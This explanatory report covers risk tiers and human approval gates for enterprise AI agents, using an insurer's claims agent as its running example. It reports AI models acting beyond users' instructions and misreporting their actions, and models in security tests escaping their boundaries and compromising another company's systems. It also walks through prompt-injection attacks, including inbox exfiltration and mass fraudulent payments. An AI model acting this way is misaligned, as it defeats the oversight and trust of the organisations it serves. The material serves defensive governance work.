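# High-Risk (Tier 3) AI Agents in Enterprises: Outside Messages, Transactions, Record Changes and Customer Decisions Without Human Approval

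## AI agents, risk tiers and human approval

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan steps towards a goal and carry them out with tools. Organisations use agents to answer customers, process invoices, resolve IT tickets and write code. Some organisations sort their agents into risk tiers to determine which controls apply. In this report, Tier 3 is the highest of three tiers. It covers agents that can write to outsiders, move money, change records that other people rely on or decide customers' cases without a person approving the action before it takes effect.

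The word "agent" has no agreed definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists common features instead of a strict definition: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. Older software agents followed fixed rules, whereas newer ones use a language model to choose the steps.

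### How tools give an agent its powers

A language model alone produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, which are functions in other software that do things like search a database or send an email. The model writes a request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. Software around the model, called the harness, runs the request with whatever credentials the organisation has supplied and returns the result to the model as text. The model then picks the next step and continues until it finishes the task or hits a limit.

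What an agent can do depends on its tools and their permissions. An agent that can only read a customer database cannot damage it, however badly the model reasons, but an agent with write access can overwrite an address after one bad inference. IMDA also separates tools by whether they reach a sealed test environment, the organisation's own systems, or systems outside it. The broadest tool is a computer with a browser, because an agent that can click and type can do nearly anything an employee could do at the same screen.

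The same loop creates a weakness because tool results reach the model as text, alongside its instructions. Text that the operator did not write or check, such as incoming email, is untrusted content, and an attacker can hide instructions in it. If the agent follows them as if they came from its user, the attack is called a prompt injection.

An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent would handle the same invoice. The employee checks it against the purchase order and escalates anything odd. The software applies fixed rules and stops when the input falls outside them. The agent interprets the invoice and related letters, and adapts when something is missing. In the guide's example, the agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about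 to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoices can keep flowing. The vendor and amount may be within the rules. The employee would have recognised the renewal as a new contract and asked someone, and the software would have stopped, but the agent may pay and commit the company to a contract that nobody there decided to make.

The running example is a claims agent at an invented insurer. It takes 400 actions a day, such as requesting documents, writing to policyholders, preparing payments and updating claim files. One action in 200 is wrong, and a wrong action costs $200 on average. If nobody catches the two errors a day, the insurer can expect to lose $400 daily, or $1 per action. At the start, the agent only reads and drafts, while a claims handler sends the messages, makes the payments and updates the records. The insurer is considering whether to hand these three tasks to the agent,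 one at a time.

### Why organisations sort agents into tiers

If the insurer had a person check all 400 actions at three minutes each, the checks would take 20 hours a day, much of it spent on document requests that do little harm when they are wrong. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. A light check on every action, on the other hand, would give payments no more protection than meeting notes.

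Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, take the perspective of a central governance team. They argue that a customised risk assessment for each agent works as a stopgap but that an organisation cannot sustain it. They propose sorting agents by capability, meaning the actions an agent can carry out on its own, rather than by tool, because many tools permit the same action and a single tool can permit many actions. This method underlies the *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, which GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, publishes especially for large organisations.

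Khoo and colleagues apply it to two hypothetical agents. A research assistant that searches the web and writes reports has 38 applicable risks, of which 10 are serious enough to need controls. A coding agent that builds web apps and puts them on a test server has 48, of which 25 need controls. The gap comes partly from the coding agent's riskier abilities and partly from its more cautious imaginary owner, who set a lower threshold for which risks count, so the totals are not directly comparable.

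The automation company Dayos, one of IMDA's case studies, assigns tasks to tiers. Before it launched an agent for internal IT requests, it scored each type of ticket on the severity of a mistake, on reversibility (whether, how fast and at what cost someone can undo the action) and on whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, including password resets, fell into Tier 1, where the agent acts without an engineer. Another 30% went to Tier 2, where the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes production deployments and permission changes.

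An agent's risk classification can become outdated. OpenAI warns that a connector that is read-only today may gain a write action in an update. Stanford's classification page for AI agents, *Know Your Risks*, tells owners to classify each system before deployment and again as its capabilities change.

### Exposure and autonomy

Published risk-tier schemes tend to use two properties of an agent, exposure and autonomy, though their names vary. Exposure is what the agent can reach and affect, and which outsiders can influence it. Autonomy is how much the agent decides and completes before anyone else makes a decision.

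IMDA similarly distinguishes "action-space" from autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions to use them. Autonomy is the agent's freedom to decide how to pursue its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. An agent told to follow a detailed procedure has less autonomy than one told to use its own judgement.

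Action-space covers what an agent can affect, but not who can influence it. IMDA's list of risk factors addresses that influence through access to external systems, which it lists under both impact, because the agent can leak data to third parties, and likelihood, because outside content can carry prompt injections. The claims agent faces both risks from its first day because it reads letters from strangers and works on files containing medical and financial details.

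*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides a finer scale for autonomy. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and names each level after the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | The claims agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs; the agent helps on demand | Suggests wording while a handler writes the letter |
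| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks; can take over at any time | Checks the policy while the handler phones the claimant |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives guidance and preferences while the agent leads | Runs the claim and asks which repair quote looks credible |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only for blockers, credentials and consequential actions | Completes the claim, but asks for a yes before paying |
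| 5 | Observer | Watches the logs and holds an emergency off-switch | Writes, pays and closes the claim alone |

An agent's level of autonomy is a design choice. Feng and colleagues describe one agent, with the same model and tools, at all five levels. A very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy. Feng and colleagues also describe an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can call only a calculator. It has high autonomy but can do almost nothing, which is a good reason not to set a risk tier by autonomy alone. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, likewise separates how independently an agent acts from how well it performs.

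Level 4 is the most loosely defined of the five levels. Two insurers could both run Level 4 agents even if only one counted payments as consequential actions, and Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential. The "user" in their scheme may also be another AI agent, so a Level 4 agent can have an approver without a person checking it. IMDA, which cites their levels, uses four degrees of involvement that all include a human, from "agent proposes, human operates" to "agent operates, human observes".

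### The human gate

A human gate is a point where an action cannot take effect until a person approves it. The claims agent prepares a payment of $900, which waits in a queue until a handler approves it. If the handler is away, the payment is not made. IMDA likewise recommends denying the action by default whenever the approval system fails or a supervisor cannot be reached.

When a person only watches an agent live, its actions go ahead unless the person stops them. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, call this "human-on-the-loop" operation and distinguish it from "human-in-the-loop" operation, where every action requires human involvement. If the person watching is away, the $900 goes out. Even an attentive watcher has to spot the error and react in time, and IMDA notes that agents' speed makes it hard to stop an unauthorised action before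 it does harm.

Audits take place after the agent has acted. Dayos has a reviewer check a sample of its agent's Tier 1 work every two weeks, which is reasonable for password resets because they can be reversed. But an audit of payments may not find an error until the recipient has withdrawn the money.

An instruction such as "ask before paying" in the agent's prompt does not enforce human approval, because the model may misread it or hidden text in an email may override it. For OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA advises enforcing approval through system-level controls where possible, since guardrails in the prompt may be bypassed or "forgotten". LatticeFlow AI's *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, which reproduces the full wording of the controls from Singapore's GovTech agency, also requires that agents have no way around the approval mechanism.

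It also matters who approves an action. Dayos calls its Tier 1 fully automated because no engineer reviews the agent's proposed fix, even though the employee who raised the ticket confirms it. Similarly, if a claimant clicks "accept" on a settlement offer, the claimant has consented to it, but nobody has checked it for the insurer. Even a qualified reviewer can approve errors, a risk that IMDA attributes to alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has usually been right.

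### Reach, blast radius and completed effect

OpenAI offers three measures for comparing deployments. An agent's *reachable surface* consists of the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send things to. Its *effective blast radius* is the harm still possible with the enforced controls in place. Its *maximum completed effect* is the most consequential result it can produce before another independent decision is required.

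OpenAI's own example, an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, is close to the claims agent. It has broad access, since it reads sensitive records and prepares messages to outsiders. Requiring human approval before a message is sent keeps a bad draft from going out. But the agent has already read the sensitive records by then, and it can still disclose the same data through another channel it has permission to use. Approval of one action therefore reduces the harm the agent could do but does not eliminate it.

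The third measure is the most useful for tiering, but it is easy to underestimate. Suppose the insurer lets its agent make payments of up to $5,000 without approval. The maximum completed effect is more than $5,000 unless something stops the agent after the first payment. An attacker who controlled the agent for a full day could use all 400 actions to make $5,000 payments and take $2 million.

An average loss can hide rare, expensive errors. The claims agent's errors cost $200 on average, which would also be the average if 99 of every 100 errors cost $100 and the other cost $10,100. At two errors a day, a $10,100 error would occur about every 50 days.

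OpenAI refers to an "independent decision" but does not require a person to make it. A payment system that refuses transfers above a threshold also limits what an agent can complete. Human approval is one way to limit the largest effect an agent can have, but showing that it is the best way would require separate evidence.

### What the approval lists have in common

Four bodies name actions that should wait for approval or for an independent check, and their lists overlap heavily.

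| Body | Outside messages | Payments | Record changes | Customer contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Material external actions | Sending funds | Changing records | Contacting customers |
| IMDA | Sending communications | Making payments | Editing sensitive data; permanent deletion | Under communications |
| Stanford | External communications; publishing | Spending | System-of-record updates; deletions | Under external communications |
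| GovTech Singapore | External communications | Financial transactions | Deleting or modifying critical data | Under external communications |

The sources give much less support for requiring human approval when an agent decides a customer's case than when it writes to the customer. Only IMDA lists decisions among the actions that need approval, and it covers only final decisions in high-risk domains such as healthcare and law. Stanford places admissions screening and financial aid decisions in its High tier and requires "human oversight" for them, which could mean approval before the agent acts or something weaker.

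The lists also differ in how binding they are. Khoo and colleagues grade the GovTech controls from Level 0, which every team must adopt, to Level 2, which they recommend for high-risk systems. They put human confirmation before high-impact or irreversible tool actions at Level 0, and user confirmation before a business transaction at Level 1, which teams may adapt. Stanford's list is among its best practices. Its separate rules for external-facing agents include AI disclosure, content filtering, continuous monitoring and a named person on call, but not human approval of each message. A public chatbot could hardly work if someone had to approve each message, but this leaves a large exception to the rule that external communications need approval, for the agents that outsiders use directly.

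The overlap should count for somewhat less than four separate endorsements. IMDA draws on GovTech's framework, so the two Singapore lists are not fully independent, and Khoo and colleagues leave the empirical validation of their risks and controls to future work. The agreement reflects a shared professional judgement about which actions are hard to reverse. That judgement seems sound, but it is not evidence of a measured reduction in losses.

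There is no common standard for risk tiers or human approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) presents IMDA's approval triggers (high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour and limits that users set for themselves) alongside the human-oversight article of the EU's AI Act, and describes meaningful control over increasingly autonomous agents as an open problem across the frameworks. Singapore's framework is voluntary (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026) and, unlike the EU Act, does not sort systems into risk classes (*Towards Agentic AI Governance*, 2026).

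Where tiers exist, their labels differ. Stanford uses Low, Moderate and High. The drug maker MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, has five levels of agency. Liu and colleagues use Tiers 1 to 3, with 3 the highest. Their framework is called ARC, as is an unrelated one from GovTech. They allow Tier 3 agents to run under rigorous controls such as third-party validation, while Dayos uses Tier 3 for work that no agent may do.

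## How exposure and autonomy combine into a tier

A tiering scheme needs a rule for combining an agent's exposure (what it can reach) with its autonomy (how freely it acts). Published schemes use four such rules: taking the highest score, multiplying the scores, weighing the likelihood of harm against its impact, or forbidding certain combinations of abilities. Two organisations that agree on an agent's exposure and autonomy can still put it in different tiers if they use different rules. The choice of rule matters most for agents that are high on one property and low on the other, such as a tool that reads medical files but only gives advice.

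### The highest score decides

In ARC, the framework by Liu and colleagues, an assessor scores an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions. One is autonomy, and most of the others describe exposure. The table shows the criteria for a 1 and a 3 on each dimension, followed by the published scores for an agent that makes payments and a rescoring of that agent by the same rubric.

| Dimension | Score of 1 | Score of 3 | Payment agent, published | Payment agent, rescored |
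|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person takes part in every action | No real-time oversight | 2 | 2 |
| Decision scope | The task at hand | The whole enterprise | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Continuous feedback loops | 1 | 1 |
| Action authority | Read-only or advisory | Full transaction execution | 1 | 3 |
| System reach | One internal system | Cross-domain or third-party systems | 1 | 3 |
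| Blast radius | One user or a small scope | Enterprise-wide or public-facing | 1 | 1 |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 1 | 2 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs fleets of agents | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public or harmless data | Regulated or most valuable data | 2 | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | No aggregation | Aggregates or infers across sessions | 1 | 1 |
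| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several tools or external paths | 1 | 1 |
| Total (average) | | | 15 (1.25) | 20 (1.67) |
| Tier | | | 2 | 3 |

An agent belongs in Tier 3 if any dimension scores 3, or if it runs at Level 5 of the autonomy scale, where the user only observes. It belongs in Tier 2 if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. It belongs in Tier 1 only if every dimension scores 1. A group of agents takes the tier of its riskiest member.

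The average score never changes an agent's tier, although Liu and colleagues keep it because they believe it separates low risk from medium risk. An agent that meets the other condition for Tier 1 has twelve scores of 1, so its average is 1 and it also meets the condition on the average. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score above 1, and that score already puts the agent in Tier 2 or Tier 3.

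Under this rule, high exposure or high autonomy alone is enough for Tier 3. Liu and colleagues score an advisory system that leaves every decision to a person. It averages only 1.42 and scores 1 for autonomy, but its one score of 3, for handling regulated data such as clinical or financial records, puts it in Tier 3. The unsupervised agent that can call only a calculator would also be in Tier 3, because it runs at Level 5.

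A questionable score keeps the published payment agent out of the top tier. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as systems that execute purchases, payments and claims, but they give their example a 1 for action authority, the level for agents that only read or advise. An agent that executes payments fits the description of a 3 much better. One with a payment cap arguably has less than "full" authority and might earn a 2, but the rubric doesn't support a 1. The rescoring also raises the scores for system reach, because payments usually pass through a bank or another outside provider, and reversibility, because recalling a payment can fail. The change to action authority alone would move the agent into the top tier.

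Liu and colleagues present their scores as illustrations and write that Tier 2 is arguably the lowest defensible level for a customer-facing transaction agent. They also name subjective scoring as a main limitation of ARC. In this case, one disputed score determines whether an agent needs controls such as third-party validation and regulatory reporting, and possibly board approval.

They also respond to the charge that ARC is too strict. As an example of what strictness might discourage, they cite ambient voice technology, which Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features, and they credit it with large gains in clinical efficiency. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. They also argue that an early warning gives developers time to build guardrails, and that products built without regard for governance will not survive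 once the rules become binding.

This is a good argument against averaging, but it does not address how many agents end up in Tier 3. Of the seven example agents, four are in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. Even a code-autocomplete tool, whose suggestions do nothing until a developer accepts them, reaches Tier 2 because it keeps session memory and sees internal code. Liu and colleagues elsewhere expect such tools to be in Tier 1. Rescoring the payment agent would put five of the seven in Tier 3, and a governance team would need another way to decide which to examine first.

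### Multiplying the scores

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) uses a product instead. The alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, starts from the worst thing that could happen if a system fails or someone misuses it, and calculates:

Risk = Criticality × Autonomy × Permission × Impact

Criticality is how much the organisation depends on the system. Autonomy is how far the system can perceive, decide and act without human approval. Permission is what the system can read, write, execute or delegate. Impact is the most harm the system could plausibly do in one adverse scenario.

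The Cloud Security Alliance multiplies four scores, for criticality, autonomy, permission and impact. Its table scores each from 1 to 3, so totals range from 1 to 81, but its text mentions a five-point scale, which would allow totals up to 625. A tool that suggests content to marketers scores 1 on everything, for a total of 1. An agent that can change access policies on live systems scores 3 for criticality, 2 for autonomy, 3 for permission and 3 for impact. The product is 54, but the alliance prints 48, which no four whole-number scores from 1 to 3 can produce. *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), the alliance's paper announcing the method, also gives 48.

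When factor scores are multiplied, requiring human approval lowers the result even if the other scores stay high. A system that scores 3 on every factor has a combined score of 81. If the organisation then requires human approval for every action, autonomy drops to 1 and the combined score falls to 27. Under ARC, which uses the highest score, the same system would stay in Tier 3 because of its other scores. The Cloud Security Alliance presents the sensitivity of the multiplied score as an advantage, since modest improvements to guardrails or permissions visibly lower it.

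However, this sensitivity is partly an artefact of how impact is scored. The alliance tells assessors to judge impact in light of the permissions and autonomy the organisation has granted, so the impact score already reflects two of the other factors. Withdrawing one permission can lower both the permission and impact scores from 3 to 2, which cuts their product from 9 to 4.

Very different systems can also have the same total. An agent with wide permissions and no supervision in an unimportant process might score 1 × 3 × 3 × 1, or 9. An advisory system that a hospital depends on might score 3 × 1 × 1 × 3, also 9. The alliance therefore advises organisations to keep the four separate scores along with the total.

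CBRA has three risk levels but no cut-off scores between them. A higher level can be expensive to comply with, because the level determines how many of the alliance's 240-odd AI controls apply. In CBRA's example, 150 controls apply to a medium-risk system and all of them apply to a high-risk one.

Without cut-offs, readers have to infer the boundaries from the examples. The alliance rates a shop's support chatbot as medium risk, even though it issues refunds by itself under preset rules, because the company could fix a mistake and would survive it. An agent that trades for a bank is high risk because it could lose millions of dollars in seconds. ARC's rubric would put both in Tier 3 because they execute transactions, and the chatbot also deals with the public. CBRA reserves its top tier for agents whose failure would be severe for the organisation or the people affected, whereas ARC includes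 any agent with a dangerous property, even if each mistake costs only $40.

### Likelihood and impact

IMDA defines risk as a function of the likelihood and severity of harm, and lists five factors for each. Severity depends on how much error the domain tolerates, the agent's access to sensitive data and to external systems, the scope of its actions, and how easily someone can reverse them. An action that triggers further obligations, such as a sale, is harder to reverse than scheduling a meeting at the wrong time. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and of the system, contact with external systems, and whether an outside party supplies or operates the agent, which can limit how much the organisation sees and controls.

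In this scheme, exposure mostly increases severity, and autonomy increases likelihood. The scheme is therefore the most direct support for the claim that exposure and autonomy together determine risk, but their effects overlap because access to external systems raises both severity and likelihood.

The autonomy factor measures only whether the agent plans its own workflow or follows a set procedure, not whether a person approves the result. An agent that follows a strict payment procedure unsupervised would therefore count as having low autonomy. An organisation that wants its tiers to reflect human approval has to add it to the assessment.

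IMDA does not assign scores or tiers to the factors. Dayos built tiers for its IT tickets, but its criteria left out how often the agent would be wrong. That omission is easier to defend before launch, when a company has little data on error rates, than after several months of operation.

### Where multiplied scores mislead

Risk managers have long used similar arithmetic in risk matrices, tables that turn a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that these tables can rank risks in the wrong order. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare perhaps fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, partly because it gives very different risks the same rating. When frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random.

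*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells an example from Cox and colleagues about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both leaks arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the small spill counts as negligible and the large one as marginal or critical. The matrix therefore rates the small leak medium and the large one high. Yet the small leak releases 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

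The same reversal can happen with the claims agent. Suppose the insurer scores likelihood as 3 for errors that occur at least weekly and 2 for those that occur about monthly. It scores impact as 1 for errors below $1,000 and 3 for those above $5,000. The agent's two daily errors at $200 each score 3 (3 × 1) and cost $400 a day. A $6,000 error once every 30 days scores 6 (2 × 3) but costs an average of $200 a day, half as much.

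Large losses may deserve extra weight because they could threaten a company's survival, which would justify the higher score for a loss of $60 million but not for one of $6,000. If the insurer wants to give large losses extra weight, it should decide how much, because the weight built into a three-point scale is arbitrary.

Cox's complaints about resolution and subjective ratings apply to CBRA, although his result about frequency and severity does not apply directly because CBRA leaves frequency out. An impact score of 3 is a label and isn't necessarily three times as bad as a 1. The same score could cover losses of $1 million and $1 billion. Multiplying it by three other labels gives a number that looks more precise than the judgements behind it.

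ARC avoids the problem with multiplication because its rule uses only the highest label. But its resolution is even lower than CBRA's, since one 3 and twelve 3s lead to the same tier. The payment agent also illustrates Cox's point that different users can give the same risk opposite ratings. IMDA gives no numbers, which avoids false precision but leaves each organisation to do the ranking.

### Forbidding a combination

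Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) assigns no scores. It lists three properties and, as long as nobody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, allows an agent to have at most two of them in one session:

- It processes untrusted content.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must not run autonomously. It needs supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

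Meta illustrates the rule with a spam email containing instructions for a mail assistant to collect the private contents of the inbox and send them to the attacker. The attack works only if the assistant can read the spam, see the inbox and send a message, so removing any one of these abilities stops it. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment without real data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent may also switch which two abilities it has during a session. For example, it can browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

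Meta's original diagram labelled every pair the rule permits "safe". Simon Willison, a software developer whose idea of a "lethal trifecta" helped inspire the rule, objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" covers any system that matters to the user's security. An agent without access to such systems can change things only where it makes little difference, such as in a sealed test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

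The reply preserves the rule, but the result then depends on which systems the organisation considers sensitive. A company that considers its public website harmless because it contains no private data could let an agent read strangers' comments and edit the site without approval. A hidden instruction in a comment could then make the agent show every customer false prices. Someone therefore has to assess exposure before applying the rule's simple count to two.

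The pair that excludes untrusted content still allows an agent to do damage by mistake. Meta's example is a coding agent that works on live internal systems with minimal human intervention and reads only material filtered by author. Outsiders would find that agent hard to manipulate, but it can still misread a task and damage a system that other people rely on. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it. An agent that satisfies the rule can therefore still belong in the highest tier.

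### The claims agent under each rule

The four rules give different results for the insurer's plan to hand over messages, payments and record updates to an AI agent. The CBRA scores are based on one reasonable reading of its scales, in which a system that controls payments is more critical than a drafting tool, because the insurer can manage without the drafting tool for a while.

| Rule | The agent drafts; a handler sends, pays and updates | The agent sends, pays and updates alone |
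|---|---|---|
| Highest score (ARC) | Tier 3, because it reads regulated data | Tier 3 |
| Product (CBRA) | 2 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 |
| Likelihood and impact (IMDA) | No tier; sensitive data raises the impact | No tier; write access and actions that are hard to reverse raise it further |
| Forbidden combination (Meta) | Permitted | Forbidden without supervision |

ARC gives the same tier before and after the handover, so the insurer cannot use it to decide when to strengthen its controls. The tier does account for the risk that a drafting agent leaks medical files through some other channel, whereas the Rule of Two permits the agent only on the assumption that no such channel exists.

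Under Meta's rule, the result changes at the first handover. The agent already reads letters from strangers and has access to private files, so letting it send even one kind of message without approval completes the combination the rule forbids. Adding payments and record changes after that does not change the result. CBRA can reflect each handover, but its units have no fixed meaning. The insurer needs an estimate in dollars to compare the three handovers with one another and with the cost of keeping a human approver.

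### Expected loss from ordinary errors

For errors that nobody plans, the calculation is simple:

Expected daily loss = actions × error rate × average cost of an error × share of errors that get through

Without a gate, all of the claims agent's errors get through, so the loss is 400 × 1/200 × $200 × 1, or $400. If a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, one fifth get through and the loss falls to $80.

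The gate therefore saves $320 a day. Since checking everything takes 20 hours, the insurer breaks even only if an hour of review costs $16 or less. A narrower gate can save more per hour. If 40 of the 400 actions are payments, and mistakes in payments account for $300 of the daily loss, then reviewing only payments takes two hours and, at the same catch rate, saves $240, or $120 per hour of review.

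The formula also shows why exposure and autonomy belong together. Exposure largely determines how much loss an error causes, while autonomy determines how many errors get through and, if IMDA is right that freer agents are less predictable, also how many the agent makes. When the two are measured quantities rather than labels, it is right to multiply them, because an agent that can affect nothing causes no loss, however autonomous it is. ARC's treatment of the calculator agent therefore seems wrong for this kind of risk.

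A gate only reduces losses from the actions that pass through it, so the insurer needs to estimate losses separately for each type of action, using that type's error rate, cost and catch rate, and then add up the estimates.

### Why a manipulated agent needs a worst-case figure

The expected loss is based on averages from normal operation, which an attack can far exceed. Someone who controls the claims agent through a prompt injection will repeat the most valuable action the agent can take. The error rate then rises from one in 200 towards one in one, and the cost per error rises from $200 to the largest payment the agent can make. With a limit of $5,000 per payment, the loss reaches $2 million a day. Even one such day in ten years would average about $550 a day, more than all the ordinary errors together.

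The insurer also cannot assume that a reviewer would catch fraud at the same rate as ordinary errors. If a reviewer still stopped 80% of the 400 fraudulent payments, the other 80 would go through, at a cost of $400,000. A competent reviewer might well notice 400 identical payments and stop them all. But an attacker could send one payment a day that looks like a normal claim, and the insurer's catch rate for honest mistakes is little help in estimating how many of those would succeed.

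It is hard to add attacks to the expected loss by multiplying the worst case by the probability of an attack, because that probability may not stay accurate once attackers respond. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper described by Willison, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules). Its 14 authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost no attacks had succeeded in the original tests of most of these defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, most failed more than 90% of the time, and people in a contest with 500 participants defeated all 12. A low attack success rate in tests with a fixed set of attacks is therefore poor evidence of how a defence will perform against an attacker who keeps trying.

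The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurer of AI systems, has proposed indicators of exposure that help to estimate the worst case without estimating its probability. They appear in its *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. The claims agent could report these indicators as follows.

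| Indicator | The claims agent |
|---|---|
| Number and type of financial actions it can start | Claim payments, up to 400 a day |
| Maximum value and speed of transactions | $5,000 each; $2 million a day |
| Volume and sensitivity of records it can access | Every claim file the insurer has opened to it, with medical and financial details |
| Outside communications and counterparties it can reach | Policyholders, and anyone else to whom it can write or pay money |
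| Critical systems, tools and providers it depends on | The claims database, the payment system and the model's supplier |
| Number of institutions or business lines sharing a component | Other insurers that use the same agent platform |
| Time to detect, contain, reverse or reconcile a wrong action | The time from the first bad payment until someone stops the agent |

For payments, multiplying three of the entries (the maximum value, the speed, and the time until someone stops the agent) gives a simple upper estimate of the possible loss. The estimate is $500,000 if the insurer notices after a quarter of the day's actions, and $28 million if it relies on an audit every two weeks. Neither ARC's dimensions nor the abilities in the Rule of Two include detection time, although it changes the possible loss here by a factor of 56.

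The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company proposed the indicators mainly to reveal dependencies that many financial institutions share, and it explicitly opposes merging them into one universal metric. As an insurer, it also has a commercial interest in making AI risks measurable. The indicators are still useful because an organisation can obtain most of them from its permission settings and transaction limits, which makes them much harder to dispute than a score from 1 to 3.

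Its proposed definition of autonomy is less helpful for tiering because it includes exposure. The definition covers how far a system can act without human approval at the time, "considering the range, duration, reversibility, and potential consequences" of its actions. The calculator agent would have little autonomy under this definition because its actions have few consequences. That may be a sensible overall judgement, but a scheme that also scores exposure separately would count it twice.

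### Agents that exceed their task

Besides making ordinary errors or being manipulated by an outsider, an agent can go beyond what its user authorised while pursuing the goal it was given. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Tests had reportedly found that the model could act beyond a user's instructions and fail to report accurately what it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

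An insurer that replaces the model behind its claims agent should reassess the agent, even if its tools and permissions stay the same, because a newer model can be worse at respecting limits. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting its actions.

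OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes security tests in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, broke out of their intended boundaries and compromised another company's systems, which nobody had told them to target. These tests are evidence against treating instructions as a limit on exposure. Because OpenAI withheld the model, they do not show how often agents in ordinary business use exceed their instructions.

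If the insurer tells its agent to pay only approved claims but gives it credentials that can pay any account, the agent's exposure score should reflect what the credentials allow. The insurer should also take the record of payments from the payment system, because an agent that has exceeded its task may misreport what it did.

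## Sending messages outside the organisation

The insurer would first let the claims agent send its own letters and emails. The wording may be the same as in the drafts a handler used to check, but an error can do more harm once the message is sent. A handler can correct a draft in a few minutes, but the insurer cannot take back a message the agent has sent. That message may disclose something the insurer had no right to share, or make a promise the insurer never meant to make.

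Suppose an agent writes an email telling a policyholder that her insurance covers a burst pipe, although her policy excludes it. An employee who reviews the draft can delete the sentence. If the agent sends the email without review, the policyholder may hire a builder, and she has a written statement to show if the insurer refuses to pay. A second email can correct the statement but cannot undo the building work. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article by McKerchar for the security company Sophos, lists sending email, deploying code and changing firewall rules as irreversible operations that need explicit human approval.

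### Statements the sender must answer for

A wrong message can cost a company money even if the software that wrote it cannot make payments. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of buying the ticket. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not grant the fare after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused.

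The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. A company is liable for this if it owes the customer a duty of care and carelessly makes a misleading statement, and the customer reasonably relies on it and loses money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The correct information on the linked page did not excuse the airline, because Air Canada could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another.

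The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees, for the chatbot's careless statement. It did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. But it based the damages on the difference between the full fare and the bereavement fare, so the airline paid about as much as if it had kept the chatbot's promise.

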